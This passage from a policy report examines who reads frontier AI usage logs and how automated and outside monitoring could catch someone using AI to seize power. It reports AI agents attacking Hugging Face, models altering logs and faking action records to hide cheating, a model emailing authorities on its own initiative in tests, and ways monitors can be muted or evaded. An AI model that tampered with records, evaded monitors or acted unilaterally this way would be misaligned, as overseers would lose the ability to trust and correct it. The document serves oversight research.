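The third step matters most for catching a plotter whose requests each look innocent. Suppose each of Maddox's odd requests is twice as likely to come from a plotter as from an honest manager, and that one manager in 100,000 is plotting. One odd request raises the chance that she is a plotter to only about 1 in 50,000. Ten of them, if each were independent evidence, would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 1 percent, which is well worth a reader's time.

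By the same sum, forty requests would make her guilt nearly certain, even though one overdue repair could easily produce forty related questions. The software has to avoid counting requests that may share one innocent explanation as forty separate pieces of evidence. It also needs records from a long period, so keeping logs only briefly weakens automated review as much as it weakens human reading.

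### A thousand alerts for ten real cases

Suppose people hold one million sessions a day with a company's models, and ten of those sessions are harmful. The software flags 99 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Even with that accuracy, the company gets about 1,000 false alerts a day and only about ten real ones. If each alert takes a person ten minutes to review, the company needs 21 people working on them full-time. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed could describe how so many false alerts affect a person's attention.

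In general, if a fraction *p* of sessions is harmful, the software catches a fraction *D* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *F* of the rest, then the share of alerts that are real is

*D* × *p* / (*D* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*))

When harmful sessions are this rare, *F* matters far more than *D*. Perfect detection would add one real alert every ten days. Cutting *F* to 0.01 percent would leave about 110 alerts a day, of which 9 percent would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless sessions.

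Plots to seize power are much rarer than ten a day. If one occurred every ten years, the system would produce about 3.65 million false alerts for each plot. The 20 people with the widest access at Maddox's company together send 2,000 prompts a day. If the same software checked only those prompts and scored each one separately, it would produce two false alerts a day, and one careful person could spend half an hour on each.

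The false-alarm rate might be higher than 0.1 percent for those 20 people. Senior staff reorganise teams, lobby legislators and ask about security as part of their jobs, so their honest work looks more like misuse than a student's homework does. Even at 5 percent, there would be 100 false alarms a day, which a small team could handle.

Whether software should send an alert or block a session depends on how much time is left to act. An alert is enough if the usurper needs months of further work, but only a block could stop a single order to armed robots. But a company that blocked everything it now flags would interrupt 1,000 innocent sessions a day and would soon be pressed to stop blocking. It would do better to send mildly suspicious sessions to a human reviewer and hold only the few kinds of request whose effects nobody could undo, such as a change to the code of a model that controls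 weapons.

### What OpenAI monitors inside the company

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning focused on internal coding. The company has since extended it to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The monitors check the models' reasoning, tool use and sequences of actions for behavior such as deception, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI wants to cover every case in which a model has access to tools.

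Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The teams then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause would come after about an hour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took three days from regaining internet access to starting the attack. The hour is a target rather than a measured result, and it starts when the monitor flags something, which may be some time after the act.

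OpenAI also says the new system would have caught the Hugging Face agents early. This is encouraging, but testing a monitor on an incident its designers have already studied can't show how it would do on one they haven't imagined, or how often it would page staff unnecessarily. Capable models can sometimes defeat such monitors. In this incident, models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the grading software, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

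OpenAI says this monitoring is meant to find models that misbehave. But a model helping someone trying to seize power might do exactly what its user asked. If Maddox asks for four persuasive messages and gets them, the model has shown no deception or disobedience for the software to detect. Some of the listed signs, such as getting around a safeguard, could appear whether the model or the user is at fault, but catching a dishonest executive would need different scoring, information about people's roles and, above all, managers willing to have their own sessions scored. Anthropic's promise to monitor its test transcripts continuously likewise concerns what its models do in tests.

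### One person at the controls

Automation can reduce the number of people a usurper must recruit. Suppose Maddox's company sends its log to an outside reader, so she needs two recruits, one inside the company and one outside. The log then grows until nobody reads the raw entries, and both the company and the outside reader rely on alerts from a single monitor, which Okafor maintains. Okafor can raise the alert threshold, exempt Maddox's account or mute the rule that would have caught her, so Maddox now needs to recruit only him. She would also need only one recruit if the monitor sent all its alerts to Varga and he decided which ones the outside reader gets.

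Maddox may not need to recruit anyone. She can complain that the software keeps interrupting her overdue repair, and Okafor can quieten the rule in good faith. The software raises 1,000 false alerts a day, so requests like hers are among the most ordinary that Okafor receives. Cloudflare left some of its certificate alerts off because they were too noisy, without anyone having to persuade it.

When fewer people read the logs, there are also fewer accidental witnesses. A person who opens a log to check a bill may notice something else and mention it to a colleague, whereas software flags only what it is built to score. If an AI model does the scoring, every warning also depends on whoever trained the model, and a secret loyalty in that model would keep warnings from both the company's analysts and the outside reader.

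The remedy is two monitors that use different rules, send alerts to different people, and are run by staff who answer to different bosses. This separation is why the State Department's own rule caught the theft that Microsoft had missed. The company can also record every change to a monitor's settings in a tamper-evident log that the outside reader checks, so the reader can see an exemption for one account the day somebody grants it.

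Outsiders can also test the monitor by planting fake suspicious sessions and checking that an alert arrives. OpenAI plans automated tests of its own controls, which could catch a broken monitor, but the company would still be running the tests. If an outside reader planted one session a week, they would find out within days that someone had switched the monitor off. A monitor set to skip only Maddox's sessions would still pass, unless the planted sessions appeared to come from her account.

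### Models that raise the alarm themselves

Some people have suggested going further and having the AI model that receives a request to help seize power report it to an outside party. The model is present at every session, so detection could take seconds. It has no salary, pension or career for a chief executive to threaten. The usurper would have to get around the model rather than win over a person who reads the logs. That might mean retraining the model, cutting its connection to the outside or using another copy. All three need technical skill, and at a large company they would probably need somebody's help.

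When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that in tests the model sometimes responded to serious wrongdoing by locking users out of a system or emailing journalists and the police. It did so when testers gave it access to tools and told it to act boldly. Anthropic warned that this behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information, and didn't present it as a safety feature. Because the behaviour depends on the model's instructions, it is also a weak barrier to a usurper who writes them.

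Even a very accurate model would often raise false alarms. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a widely used system would send the authorities 1,000 unfounded accusations every day. At one false alarm per million sessions, it would still send one a day, each naming a person whose employer or government might act before investigating. Someone trying to seize power could also feed the model forged evidence to get a rival reported.

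Slavkovik and van der Torre (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, accept that machines might sometimes break confidentiality for good reasons, as human whistleblowers do, but want principles to govern it. They call on regulators to decide what machines may report and how the law should protect the people who develop such machines. Regulation would be better than leaving each company to decide, since a company could have the reports sent to its own legal department. But if the usurper is the head of government, a rule that sends every report to the police could give the evidence to the usurper's subordinates. The government could also use such a rule to learn its opponents' plans, for example by defining a strike as a coup. The law would have to name several recipients who don't answer to one another, such as a court, a committee with members from rival parties and a foreign regulator.

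The recipients would also need enough staff to read the reports. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that whistleblower programmes work better with financial rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, advice for potential whistleblowers, and adequate staff and funding. All their cases involve humans. A model would not need rewards or protection from retaliation, but the programme would need more staff and funding, because software can send far more reports than people do. OpenAI's email about Medicare waited in an inbox for a day and a half, even though it came from a large company, concerned a real break-in and offered supporting evidence.

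A more modest version would have the model refuse the request and flag the session to an independent reader, who could look at the rest of the user's log before telling anyone else. A false alarm would take ten minutes of the reader's time instead of sending the police to somebody's home, so the model could flag weaker suspicions. A usurper could try to recruit this reader too, which is a reason to send each flag to two readers at once.

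## Who reads the logs of frontier AI systems today?

In late 2026, almost everyone who can open an AI company's usage logs works for that company. Outside evaluators gained some access during the year, but only on terms the companies agreed to. No American or European AI law yet in force requires outsiders to read usage logs.

### Inside the company

Companies publish little about which employees read the logs, or whether those employees ever look at what executives do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers disclose roughly how many people can use their internal models, how senior those people are, whether their interactions are logged, and how the company audits all this. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive details. Outsiders still couldn't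 read the logs, but an auditor could compare them with what the company disclosed. If 300 people have access and the log shows only 290 accounts, for example, the auditor should ask about the other ten.

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, so it matters whether the directors can learn what is in the logs without going through management. Many large companies have an internal audit department that reports directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest that such auditors could examine logs and monitoring systems, and test whether the logs capture the interactions that matter. The paper reports little evidence that anyone currently checks AI companies this broadly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assuring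 the board that risk controls work, but each company decides who. Gomez and colleagues also repeat a warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed publicly known outside reading of an AI company's logs followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to do it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, agreed the terms on July 29, nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave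 them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

Accounts of the period they covered differ. Forlini gives July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 to July 13, but say that nearly all the records they reviewed date from July 7 or later. Neither period includes the message boards that agents had been using in training since May.

OpenAI's staff gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data, and often got it, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The first 285 or so transcripts came from an OpenAI search for signs of the intrusion, and a broader set of almost 1,200 arrived only for the third visit. The investigators say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding,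 so their report would have been thinner if OpenAI had kept to the original two days.

To read every transcript, each investigator would have had to get through 72 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens, longer than the complete works of Shakespeare. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not notice them lying, but could not rule it out.

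About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, all apparently small tests. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that none of the tampering it observed had altered its monitors' logs, unless OpenAI counted only changes to existing entries. The investigators found no such changes either.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated itself. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they marked a redaction. One marked passage concerned how the main model was trained and used.

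This was a serious investigation, and OpenAI seems to have helped. But the attack was already public, and software had carried it out. If the log entries had been about OpenAI's chief executive, the staff who chose the transcripts would have been choosing evidence against their own boss.

### Evaluators with desks at the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On September 29 both companies and other large AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a commitment to use independent outside auditors. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see. Each company has negotiated access separately with each evaluator.

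Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for this sort of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that checking a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. The risk also depends on things only an insider can see, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use.

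Outsiders had some access before September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received some results of the company's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

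Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that it was working with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
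| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and how well its monitors work | One training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, including during internal use | Four months; OpenAI approves whom the team talks to |
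| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the strongest terms at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

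Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to be an evaluator, and the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues against such ties, according to Tom's Guide.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its right to publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the other terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.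 If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce's task, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is limited to reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its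 relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

Some of these evaluators may well read records of what staff asked the models to do. METR will see monitoring records for one training run, and Apollo will check whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. But both are looking for misbehaving models, so they would notice a dishonest executive only by accident.

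### What the laws require

The laws mostly require that logs or reports exist.

| Law | What it requires | Must an outsider read usage logs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | No, though authorities may ask for them |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports and a channel for whistleblowers | No |
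| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Quarterly summaries, incident reports and registration | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine |

The EU AI Act has the most explicit rules on logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 21 lets a national authority demand them if it gives its reasons. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The rules would probably not cover a chief executive's conversations with an internal research model, and the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or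 national security purposes.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how AI regulations treat models that a company uses only internally. California and New York both require large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state a confidential summary every three months. The state receives no underlying data and has no independent way to check the summary. Both laws also require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively".

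For models used only internally, EU regulators mainly get a high-level description of a company's safety processes, because companies must submit detailed reports only when they put a model on the market. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

Some regulators can demand detailed records, but only if they already know what to ask for and whom to ask. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would let the Department of Energy request a company's code, training data and models. If a company never released its strongest model, the department might have no reason to ask.

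The Illinois audits could make more difference, but an auditor can confirm that a company follows its written safety plan without reading any log entries. The audits' value for this purpose therefore depends on whether auditors read a sample of the entries, including those of senior staff.

### Courts, customers and classified networks

A court can force a company to keep its logs and hand them over, but somebody has to sue first. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September, and the publishers later won an order for 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI fought both orders, so the publishers gained access against its wishes. They were looking for copied newspaper articles, though, not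 for attempts to seize power.

Public investigators may now obtain more records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry. Both can demand internal records, but they will tend to ask about incidents they already know of.

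Some business customers have an agreement that the AI company will not store their prompts or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets and medical records, but it also means that nobody at the company can look back over months of requests. The 2025 preservation order did not cover these customers. Software can still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps the results of such safety checks even under these agreements. The customer may keep its own log, but if the usurper runs the customer's organisation, the usurper controls what may be the only copy.

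When OpenAI announced an agreement in early 2026 to supply models for the US military's classified networks, it said the models would run in the cloud with OpenAI's own safeguards and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. This is better than running the models on military machines with nobody from the supplier present, but the involvement of cleared staff doesn't by itself mean they can read the logs. They also couldn't lawfully share what they saw with a newspaper or most of the public.

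### A chief executive misuses an internal model

Suppose Maddox's questions were her chief executive's idea, and he now asks the internal model himself. Over six months he asks who approves changes to the training code, which engineers might object, and how a model could hide a loyalty to one person. His company obeys California's law and has signed an agreement with outside evaluators similar to METR's with Anthropic.

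| Reader | What they see | What they could do | How he could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varga's analysts | His entries, unless his account is exempt | Tell Varga | Dismiss them, or have Varga close the case |
| Internal auditors, if the company has any | Whatever their plan covers | Tell the board | Use his influence over the directors |
| Outside evaluators | Records relevant to their assessment, but no privileged material | Publish a warning | Label the work as legal advice, or let the agreement end |
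| State regulators | A quarterly summary that his staff write | Ask questions | Leave it out of the summary |
| A court | Nothing until somebody sues | Order disclosure | He can't, once there is a case |

If Okafor can still switch off recording for one account, the chief executive needs to recruit at most one person, and no one if Okafor believes the work is confidential legal advice. The limit on privileged material would then give the outside evaluators a respectable reason not to ask about the missing entries.

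If the recording stays on, evaluators and auditors add separate ways for the entries to reach a reader, provided they get them without going through Varga. The chief executive couldn't easily recruit six METR staff, but he would know which records they were studying and when their agreement ended, so he could wait until it did. Stix and colleagues, who worry about this kind of undetected accumulation of power, propose two bodies to supervise how a company uses its own models, with technical monitoring and human review. They address their recommendations to the companies, so the chief executive might choose the members of both bodies.

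An analyst who sees the log entries and reports them is the person most likely to stop someone from using AI to seize power. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns and to update them monthly on the investigation. The company must brief its officers and directors on the reports every quarter, but it may leave out any officer accused in a report. New York's law has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper.

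California's protection may not cover an analyst who asks who approves a change to training code. The law defines catastrophic risk by events such as mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models escaping their developer's control. The analyst might have to argue that a secretly loyal model would eventually cause one of these events, knowing that her protection could depend on winning the argument.

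An analyst who is suspicious of her chief executive might prefer to tell outside evaluators. METR has proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with their staff, which would make this much safer for her. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An OpenAI analyst would therefore have to hope that the person Apollo contacted did not report to the chief executive.
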